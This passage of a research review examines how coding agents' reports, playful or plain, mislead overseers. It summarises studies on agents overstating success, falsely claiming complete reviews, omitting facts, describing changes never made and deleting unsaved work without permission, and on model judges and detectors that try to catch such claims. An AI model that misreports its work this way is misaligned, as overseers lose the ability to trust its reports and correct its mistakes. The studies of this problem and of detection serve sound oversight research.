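Overseers may also have to decide whether "a little gremlin" is the agent's assessment of the fault or just its way of talking. In conversation, a colleague's tone of voice would usually make this clear. Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments and found that people overestimate how well they convey tone in e-mail. They attribute this to the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view, because the sender "hears" the intended tone in the words and the recipient doesn't.

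The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three studies in which people often failed to detect sarcasm in e-mails and texts. Some mistook a friendly joke for an attack, and others mistook a sarcastic jibe for praise.

Missing sarcasm misleads a reader more than missing a playful metaphor, because the reader takes away the opposite of the intended meaning. Someone who misses the joke in "gremlin" still knows that something was wrong with the program. The greater risk is in the words around it, which may understate the problem. When a programmer jokingly calls a catastrophic fault "a tiny hiccup", colleagues who know how bad it is will understand. An agent trained on such programmers' messages could write the same phrase to an overseer who knows nothing about the fault and has no reason to suspect a joke.

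Kruger's explanation depends on how a person imagines the recipient, so it doesn't automatically apply to agents. It does apply to developers who forward an agent's summary, since they may have learned the agent's jokes during the session.

### How models' wording changes what people believe

Studies of language models show more directly what overseers can lose when a report omits the agent's uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with the confidence 301 people had in those answers. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, or to its own answer being true. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, but did not see this figure, and estimated the chance that the model was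 right.

For a right answer and a wrong answer drawn at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the useful information about reliability in the models' confidence therefore never reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

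In a second experiment, the explanations contained "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose clearly at each step. Longer explanations also raised confidence but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate and better at separating right from wrong. Readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because most of them knew too little about subjects such as physics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. An experienced programmer who learns that an agent is unsure can at least check the file.

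This is good evidence for one of the critics' points. Readers use a plain "I am not sure", so they lose a helpful signal when an agent instead writes "the gremlin seems to have moved out". But the experiment included no metaphors, and readers might find "seems to" just as helpful in a playful sentence.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) offers support to defenders of figurative wording. The researchers asked models to include an expression of confidence in each answer, and found that GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its most strongly worded answers across five languages, and in 11% of those in English. They also discuss earlier experiments with a finding more relevant to work reports, that people rely on a plain statement with no sign of confidence even more than on one that begins "I'm certain". Editing "evicted the retry gremlin"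 into "fixed the retry bug" makes the claim clearer and may also make it more persuasive, without giving the reader any better reason to believe it.

How the model words its doubt also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is uncertainty, but..." did. The impersonal version may sound like a general disclaimer.

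Their own experiment tested ways to display a model's uncertainty instead of putting it into words. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a control group saw no scores. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and follow fewer links, as though they were treating the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

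General warnings also have mixed results. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that explaining the risks of health chatbots lowered people's trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale but left them just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the chatbot. An overseer might likewise say that agents are unreliable and still approve the next pull request without hesitation.

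Asking an agent to replace its metaphors with "probably" and "almost certainly" raises another problem. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the confidence behind a model's use of such words changes with the kind of question. "Probably" could therefore mean different levels of confidence in a report about a web page and a report about a database. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that prompting models to consider their own confidence makes their wording only somewhat more consistent. Both studies used mainly short answers, so they don't establish how consistent an agent is at the end of a long job.

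### When the overseer is another model

Many companies use a language model to judge whether an agent has finished its task, and these judges can also misread confidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent changed bookings, issued refunds or fixed phone problems. A program compared the final state of the database with the customer's request. In some failed jobs, the agent wrote that it had succeeded.

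Advani gave a sample of the jobs to five model judges, with several sets of instructions. Given one real success and one false one, the best judge picked out the false one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't help. Among jobs where the agent had failed, judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the agent closed with phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" than when it admitted failure.

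Some of that difference is reasonable, because an agent's admission that it couldn't issue a refund is excellent evidence that there was no refund. But the judge is mistaken to treat a confident message as nearly as good evidence that the refund was issued.

To test the effect of the message directly, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 jobs. But the rewriting changed the claims as well as the tone. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became "Your refund has been processed", which was false. The test therefore shows that a judge can accept a false claim even when it has the record of the agent's actions. It doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording, and none of the messages used playful metaphor.

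Misleading language can't be the judges' only problem. The best result, 64%, came from a judge that was not given the closing message, so removing the prose helped a little but left most of the errors. Advani also tested judges on coding agents that ended with a database entry and no prose. The best of these judges scored 54%, apparently because judges wrongly classified a long series of actions as a finished job.

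A simple program that learned which words and actions go with false successes caught 72% of them when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of jobs, compared with 13% for the best judge. But its accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline jobs and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, because the vocabulary was different. A program that has learned to flag "your refund has been processed" might miss "the refund gremlin has left the building" for the same reason.

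The judges in Advani's study are now well behind the best models. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on whether documents were up to date. When the judges received a faulty record along with the documents, they missed problems that they had caught from the documents alone. Rewording the fault in the record did not help any of the four judges. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the missed problems again when they were warned that the record was incomplete, or when it was presented as less authoritative, but their false alarms also returned. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed a small effect of wording. Still, the result suggests that what a judge trusts can matter more than how the text it reads is worded.

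### "Production-ready" and other plain overstatements

Defenders of playful reports can reply that the phrases that misled Advani's judges were plain. Coding agents also use plain phrases that mislead. Jadhav's example is "production-ready", meaning fit for real customers to use, which Claude Code reportedly applied to mock-ups of a user interface. Jadhav uses Grice's maxims to separate this problem from that of "load-bearing". "Production-ready" overstates the evidence, while "load-bearing" becomes unclear through overuse. This is one writer's analysis, not an experiment, but the distinction is useful because an agent can write clearly and still be badly calibrated.

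Yang and colleagues studied real sessions and found that overstated success was the most common kind of unfaithful claim. They give examples with no playful wording. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors and trimmed the output to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported, "All clean." The line shows only that the check finished and changed nothing, so the files could still have contained errors. Another agent started a plugin with a simulated client in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that the plugin would now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

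Models also differ widely in how often they overstate their conclusions. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested models on investigating faults and deciding when to close the case. The rate of overstated conclusions ranged from 5% for GPT-6 Sol to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. A model that is good at finding faults can still overstate how firmly it has established them. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the cause in 89% of cases but overstated its conclusions in 55%.

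Metaphor's defenders are right that plain language isn't enough, since it can also mislead, but that doesn't make vague metaphors harmless. The two can also fail in different ways. "Production-ready" makes the reader too sure, whereas "hanging by a thread" leaves one reader too sure and another too doubtful.

For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest a report that keeps the successful test, mentions the simulated client and adds that "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked" (OpenCode is the program the user wanted to run the plugin in). They warn against overcorrecting, because an agent that withdraws the whole claim also hides the progress it made.

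## Do false and missing statements do more harm than wording?

The agent that wrote "All clean" after an inconclusive check misled its user in plain English. Skeptics think that false claims like this one and omitted facts do far more harm than playful metaphors like "gremlin". Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with records of what the agents did. They found that false and missing statements are common and sometimes harmful, but none compared playful reports with plain ones. Three of the studies draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, so their results overlap.

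### A database repair that created no tables

Yang and colleagues describe a developer whose server kept giving errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and assured the developer that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then rechecked the routine it relied on, which discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment.

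The agent had changed the code, as the diff would have confirmed, but its claim about the result was false. Yang and colleagues collected cases like this by looking for sessions in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They found 395 such claims and could establish what was wrong with 339 of them.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
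| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests and wrote "Done", but it had sent the change to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without ruling out the others. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent placed a fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed. |

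The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two kinds.

These shares cover only the false claims that users noticed. A developer soon finds out that a server still doesn't start, but may never check a count of to-do items, so overstated success could make up a smaller share of all false claims. Developers also have to understand a claim before they can dispute it, and "the table gremlin has moved out" is harder to test than "the tables now exist." This method of collecting cases therefore probably misses some false claims made in vague language.

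A small result from a different setting also suggests that unsupported reports tend to be claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, the record did not support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them.

### How common false claims are and what they cost

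Yang and colleagues estimated how common unfaithful claims are by examining one report from each session in a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions. One researcher compared the claims with the earlier conversation and log, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). Of those reports, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

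The researchers couldn't settle some claims because evidence was missing, so the true share in this sample may be higher. They also warn against applying the figure to other developers, since SWE-chat attracts early adopters who work in public repositories.

When users challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes. The recorded time excludes the time users spent reading and typing between the agent's replies, so it doesn't measure human labor. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages in other sessions, though some were presumably annoyed by the broken software as well as by the agent's report.

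A claim that nobody questions can hide a bigger problem than unclear wording. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files with planted defects, then used the logs to check which files each agent had looked at. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 409 of these incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review. In another 213, it didn't mention the gap, even though the prompt had asked it to explain how it chose what to review. Together, these were 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

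Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that looked at every file. One would expect an agent that skips files to miss more defects, and the false claim didn't cause the misses. But it took away the overseer's reason to check the skipped files.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of problems in 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a model to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and kept 16,118 that a second check supported. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. In one, a developer asked for a complete check of a task, and the agent replied that all ten parts were finished. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because a database column was missing.

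Agents violated an explicit instruction in 38.33% of episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%. Both problems were more common than misreporting, but misreporting's share of episodes grew over time, even as episodes became less frequent.

In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent acted without permission, for instance by deleting work the developer had not saved to the project's history. The worst damage in these sessions therefore came mainly from what agents did, regardless of how they reported it. However, the method can't detect harm from a false claim that the developer never discovered, because that developer had no reason to object.

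False claims may be less common when someone else can see the result. In Advani's simulated customer-service jobs, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline jobs and 47% of failed retail jobs, but in 3% of failed phone-support jobs, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The jobs also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish that the customer's ability to check caused the lower rate.

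### Using a model to check the claims

Yang and colleagues also built a program to compare reports with logs. FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, receives a complete report and the records of the work that preceded it. It doesn't see what happened later, such as a user's complaint. It works in three steps:

1. It picks out the checkable claims in the report.
2. It searches the records for evidence about each claim, guided by the kinds of error in the table above. It checks, for example, whether a reported test result belongs to the version of the code that the agent named.
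3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons.

The researchers compared FaithDetector with simply asking the same model, given the same material, to find unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% for the simple request. Its alarms were correct 90.93% of the time, compared with 78.75% for the simple request.

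The F1 score combines the two figures for each method. For FaithDetector on unfaithful claims, it is:

2 × 90.93 × 86.98 ÷ (90.93 + 86.98) ≈ 88.9

FaithDetector scored 97.21 on faithful claims, and the average of the two scores is 93.06. The simple request averaged 80.42.

In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the error, but the simple request didn't. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there. The researchers had accepted the claim because that kind of installation normally creates the file.

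These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, which may share some of the detector's mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found much lower agreement between a human and Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, on whether logs supported agents' claims. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 66 supported and the human judged 36 supported. The two agreed on 55 claims, which is little better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

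Most of the disagreements between the model and the human favored the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected and rejected seven that the human accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% is similar, but it is a share of reports rather than claims, so neither figure confirms the other.

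### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich put more trust in their measure of what reports leave out, which they based on 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Suppose the agent that repaired the billing program took 20 actions: 13 reads and searches, three edits and four test runs. Its literal report refers to two of the edits and one test run, so the report's omission is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85.

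In the real sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The researchers also gave a model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Compared with the log, the model's lists had an average F1 of 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Even a good report can score this badly. A reader of the literal billing report who correctly inferred two edits and one test run, and nothing else, would get an F1 of 0.26. Yet the owner of the billing program would still learn from that report what changed, what the agent tested and what it didn't check.

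The length of a report also limits its score. Each claim can match at most one action, so with the median four claims and 59 actions, omission is at least 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that reports have to be shorter than logs.

The billing agent could reduce its omission from 0.85 to 0.20 by listing all 13 reads and searches, but that would only waste the owner's time. Deleting the warning that it hadn't tried the live server would leave its omission at 0.85, because a statement about something the agent didn't do matches no action. The measure therefore penalizes leaving out routine steps but gives no credit for the most useful sentence in the report. Omission also had little connection with later trouble, as it was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

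The researchers also found that agents dropped an average of 27.7% of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to follow the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. An overseer might then not learn that the agent had departed from its plan, although the researchers point out that such a report can still be right about the outcome.

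### Questions that a report can't answer

A better measure of omission is what a reader can find out from the report. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, gave agents 37 reported problems from public Python projects. Each agent investigated the problem, wrote a fix, ran tests and then assessed the remaining risks, reporting to the user after each stage.

At each of these four points, a model extracted facts from the full record, including commands, their output and the agent's reasoning, and turned some of them into questions. A model then answered each question twice, once from the agent's reports so far and once from the full record. Over 4,799 questions, it scored 52.0% with the reports and 92.7% with the full record. Text visible in the terminal raised the score with the reports to 73.6%. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked the questions, so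 they could supply the missing facts, but a user would have to know what to ask.

A working repair doesn't guarantee an informative report. After 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, the reports still scored 34.8 points lower than the full record.

Some missing facts matter much more than others. One agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, discovered that its change could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then visited from another device, the site could fail instead of logging them out. The agent's reports didn't explain this. In another session, an agent ran a command that undid the agent's changes and then crashed before running any tests. The agent restored the changes from a backup and ran the tests successfully. Its reports left out the crash, but an overseer probably didn't need to know about it.

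The study counts both as losses. To see whether the gap came mostly from trivia, Xu and colleagues had two models label which questions would be useful to a supervisor. On 125 questions that both labeled useful, the score was 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record. The reports therefore left out important facts too, at least if the models' labels are close to what a human supervisor would choose.

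Two people then labeled 195 facts from the gap. Facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the question made up 55.4% of the gap by one person's labels and 59.2% by the other's. Facts that the reports didn't mention at all made up 42.1% and 33.7%. For example, one agent mentioned a test with a fake version of psql, a database program, but not the two scripts it had written or what each one did.

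Adding another vague mention changed the score by −0.2 percentage points across 99 cases, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding evidence from the log raised the score by 18.9 points more than adding a vague mention did. The researchers chose this evidence while they could see the correct answers, so some of it nearly gave the answers away. Without the 11 cases where this was most obvious, the gain was 13.8 points.

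Reports can become more informative without getting longer. At 129 checkpoints, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length. The score rose from 67.2% to 75.5% with an ordinary rewrite and to 75.7% with one that focused on the kinds of fact agents usually omit. The small difference suggests that this focus added little when length was limited. In another comparison, the researchers kept the original reports and attached summaries of roughly equal length. Summaries that focused on commonly omitted facts scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary ones.

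Restored facts may not account for all of the eight-point gain, because a rewrite also changes the wording. The readers were all models, and a person might remember less of a long report or notice a risk that no question covered.

### How these studies would count a gremlin

Yang and colleagues checked whether claims had support, not whether a reader would understand them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich came closer to measuring clarity, because their extraction program flagged claims that named a file, a command or a test result. Their study didn't compare playful and plain reports, though someone could use that flag to do so.

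Tang and colleagues recorded only problems with following a developer's instructions or intentions, not general preferences. Their rules exclude the criticism that an agent was "too verbose / too terse" unless the developer had objected. None of their seven main categories covers unclear writing. If an agent wrote "gremlin" after a developer had asked for plain English, that would probably count as a violated instruction, but a developer merely asking what "gremlin" meant might not be counted at all. The small number of complaints about wording in the results therefore can't show that wording caused little trouble.

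In one small check, Xu and colleagues paraphrased some of the evidence they had added to reports, preserving names and values. The score rose by 6.3 points when one model read the reports and fell by 4.3 and 10.0 points with two others. Only the 10.0-point drop was clearly more than chance. Wording may therefore affect what a model gets from a report, but these were ordinary paraphrases, and the effect had no consistent direction.

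Under Yang and colleagues' rules, researchers would also label the same playful phrase differently depending on the log and on how they read the phrase. The cases below are invented.

| Phrase in the report | What the records contain | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "The suite vouches for it." | The agent ran every test, and all passed. | Faithful, if the phrase means only that |
| "The suite vouches for it." | The agent ran no tests. | Unfaithful, if the phrase implies a test run |
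| "The suite vouches for it." | The test output is missing. | Unresolved |
| "Evicted the retry gremlin!" | The agent limited one retry loop and missed another. | Unfaithful if "gremlin" covers both loops, otherwise faithful |
| "Now it gives up with dignity." | The function stops with a named error. | Perhaps no checkable claim |

The last row shows a problem with using these counts to compare styles. Yang and colleagues don't count a phrase as a claim if it is too vague to check. Suppose an agent's report makes ten checkable claims, two of them false. If the agent replaces those two with remarks about gremlins, the report has eight claims, all true. It moves from the 37% of reports with an unfaithful claim to the 63% without one, though the agent's overseer knows no more about the work than before. A vague literal phrase such as "improved robustness" would have the same effect.

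Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's omission measure could be just as lenient. If their matching program linked "Evicted the retry gremlin!" to the edit, the phrase would lower measured omission as much as a sentence giving the function and the new limit. Xu and colleagues' questions would reveal the difference, because a reader asked how many attempts the function now makes could answer from the playful report that keeps all the facts, but not from the short one about the evicted gremlin.

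### Comparing the two harms

When a playful report keeps its facts, the evidence suggests that its wording does less harm than a false claim would. An unfamiliar metaphor that readers can work out is known only to slow them slightly, while a false claim can leave a broken program in use. If readers can't work out a metaphor, such as "gremlin", a developer might need one message to ask what it means, compared with an average of 4.3 to deal with a challenged false claim. The difference in total messages is proportionally smaller if such metaphors are more common than false claims. For example, if 100 reports each contained one such metaphor and 37 also contained a false claim, following up on everything would take 100 messages for the metaphors and about 160 for the false claims.

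Hardly any set of reports would be that puzzling, and a count of messages leaves out the damage from false claims that nobody challenges. Still, the calculation shows that a small harm can add up if it occurs in nearly every report.

When a metaphor replaces a fact, the harm from the wording can't be separated from the harm from the missing fact. "Evicted the retry gremlin!" mentions the repair without enough detail, which is the largest category of loss in Xu and colleagues' study. Critics can reasonably attribute some of that category to wording, but they can't say how much, and the example of the fake psql test contains no playful metaphor.

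Nobody has tested whether false and missing statements are as common in plain reports as in playful ones. An easy first test could use the 435 reports that Yang and colleagues have already labeled. Someone could sort them by whether they contain a playful metaphor, without looking at the labels, and then compare the rates of unfaithful claims. The comparison would need to be between reports from the same model, because models differ in honesty as well as style. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% to 96% across models.

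The sample may be too small to answer the question. If 40 of the 435 reports were playful, their rate would have to differ from the others' by about 16 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The sessions may also be too old to include enough playful reports. Tang and colleagues' data end in April 2026, when users were just beginning to complain about "load-bearing". The team identified only 517 of the 20,574 sessions as coming from Codex, where employees would soon notice mentions of goblins.

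## Do code reviewers notice when a summary misleads?

A false or unclear summary does less damage if somebody compares it with the code before accepting the change. Pull requests are a good place to study whether reviewers do this, because reviewers have both the description and the diff, and GitHub records whether they accepted the change.

### Descriptions of changes that never happened

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests that five agents (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) had opened in public projects. A scoring formula flagged 406 of them (1.7%) for high message-code inconsistency, meaning that the description matched the code poorly. Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Accepted requests that had been flagged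 took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for other accepted requests.

Two annotators classified the problems in 432 request descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. Of these, 45.4% listed changes the agent had never made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. The rest fell into five rarer types.

The most common type of misleading description claims changes that were never made. Maintainers who merge such a request may believe they have fixed a fault when the code is the same as before. When a description understates the changes, maintainers may merge some that nobody meant to approve. The agents tended to make different mistakes, with claims of changes that never happened accounting for 74.0% of Copilot's cases and understatement for 52.8% of Cursor's.

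### Scoring one pull request

The formula combines three scores between 0 and 1. The scope score depends on whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. The file-type score depends on whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among those the agent edited. The task-type score depends on whether the wording suits the kind of job, such as a bug fix. File types get the most weight because they are the easiest to verify:

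score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Suppose the agent that repaired the billing program opens a pull request with the description "Fix endless retries in the client, add tests and update the documentation", but the diff contains only the change to `client.py`. The description is about the right length for a small change, so scope might get 0.8. "Fix" suits a bug fix, so task type might get 0.9. The missing tests and documentation pull file type down to 0.2:

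0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.59

Gong and colleagues flagged any request that scored below 0.61, so they would have flagged this one. If its file-type score had been 0.3, the total would have been 0.63 and the request would have passed, even though the tests would still have been missing.

They chose 0.61 as the cutoff because it worked best on 600 requests that two of the researchers had labeled by hand. Even on those requests, only 74% of the ones it flagged were misaligned, and it caught only 55% of the misaligned ones.

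The formula doesn't measure clarity. "Fixed a gremlin in the client and its tests" could score well if the agent edited both files, but a reviewer still wouldn't know what the fault was. "Evicted the retry gremlin!" is accurate, but the formula might flag it because it is short and lacks the usual vocabulary of a bug fix. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss subtle mismatches and penalize concise, correct descriptions. Their results therefore can't show whether figurative descriptions mislead reviewers more often than literal ones.

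### Why 1.7% is so far below 37%

Two studies of misleading summaries report very different rates, partly because they counted different things. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of work reports. Gong and colleagues found a mismatch in only 1.7% of pull requests, but they gave each description a single score for its overall resemblance to the diff and treated partial matches as consistent when calculating that rate.

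If the billing agent edited the test file and wrote "All 14 tests pass" without running any of them, Yang and colleagues would count the claim as unfaithful. The formula would probably give the same description a high score, since the agent did edit a test file and a diff can't show whether anyone ran the tests. It also wouldn't detect a wrong number of attempts. A reviewer's chance of encountering a false statement in an agent's pull request is therefore probably well above 1.7%, but these two figures aren't enough to calculate it.

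### Rejection is weak evidence of detection

The low acceptance rate may not mean that reviewers saw the mismatch and turned the request down, because much of the gap comes from one agent. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and projects accepted only eight of those. Projects accepted most of the flagged requests from the other four agents. The published figures for those four work out at 107 acceptances among 172 flagged requests, or 62%, compared with 82.5% of their unflagged ones, which is a gap of about 20 percentage points instead of 52.

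Many of Copilot's flagged requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer can close an empty request without checking whether its description is accurate. A confused agent may also write both bad code and a bad description of it, and a reviewer could reject the code without noticing the description.

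The flagged requests also received less discussion, averaging 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments each, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for the others. This may mean that reviewers weren't regularly catching descriptions of work that didn't exist, but they could also have noticed the problem and closed the request without commenting.

The difference in merging time depends on very few cases. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 merged requests that were flagged, and those took about 34 hours on average. For the overall average to reach 55.8 hours, the remaining three must have averaged about five weeks. Gong and colleagues still found that flagged requests were less likely to succeed and slower to merge after allowing for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. The association is therefore probably real but much smaller than the headline figures imply, and it doesn't establish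 that reviewers noticed anything misleading.

Reviewers do sometimes object to how an agent presents its work, but they can apparently still accept the change. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) analyzed comments on pull requests from the same public collection and found that negative comments were often about presentation and did not reject the code. Cursor's pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments, yet projects merged 65% of those requests, a higher rate than for any other agent except Codex.

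### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers describe themselves as hard to fool. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About 65% said they start out trusting the AI-written changes less. The table shows part of the results for two other questions.

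| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| *What most often convinces you that you have checked enough to approve?* | | |
| My own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| *What do you usually do if you can't verify one part in time?* | | |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
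| Approve it and write down the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The drop in reliance on explanations could be due to chance, but the other four differences are too large for that. Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they take. Working out the purpose of a change from its description ranked first for human-written changes and fourth for AI-written ones, while running the code moved up. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code".

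If reviewers work this way, neither a false description nor a playful metaphor like "gremlin" should do much harm, because hardly anyone approves an AI-written change because of its explanation. But Rahman and colleagues asked people what they do rather than observing them. Most reviewers know they should reason through the critical cases, and it is easier to choose that answer in a survey than to do it at the end of the week with a backlog of requests.

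Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found similar caution. It asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. When the change reorganized code without altering what it did, 146 respondents were less willing if AI had written it and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and mentioned explanation from a human, so the researchers treat these differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

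### What reviewers did in experiments

Researchers who directly tested the effect of an AI label didn't find the caution that reviewers report. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 developers review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. Some developers saw a revision labelled as written by a person, and others saw one labelled as written by AI. Only some revisions were correct. The label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions, but complexity did. Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

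The survey respondents may still be right about themselves. A label on one revision is a much weaker signal than a sprawling agent-written pull request that nobody can answer questions about, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. But knowing that AI wrote something apparently isn't enough to make reviewers treat it differently.

A reviewer who can't easily follow complex code has more reason to rely on the description. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026), which analyzed 80,000 pull requests, reports that descriptions are also more common on complex changes. Reviewers may therefore rely on summaries most when the summaries are hardest to check. This is an inference from two separate studies, since Singh and colleagues varied the code and not the summary.

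Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use a coding agent on Python tasks. Depending on the task, the researchers had the agent produce correct code, a defect that made the checks fail, or a silent defect that passed them. People readily found the defects that made checks fail, but they often missed the silent ones and were still highly confident. Some ran only general checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it.

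The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described how this happens. One user asks an agent to build something, checks a few functions and carries on without reading the code. Another became more careful after discovering that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". Neither a playful nor a sober summary of a silent defect alerts the reader in this way.

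### Clearer displays can make people surer without making them more accurate

Critics of playful metaphor hope that overseers will catch more mistakes if agents describe their work more clearly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested something close to this with an agent that browses the web. The agent leaves a trace, a running account of its steps with summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with 12 people, participants found these traces long and tiresome. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the order contained only two of the three.

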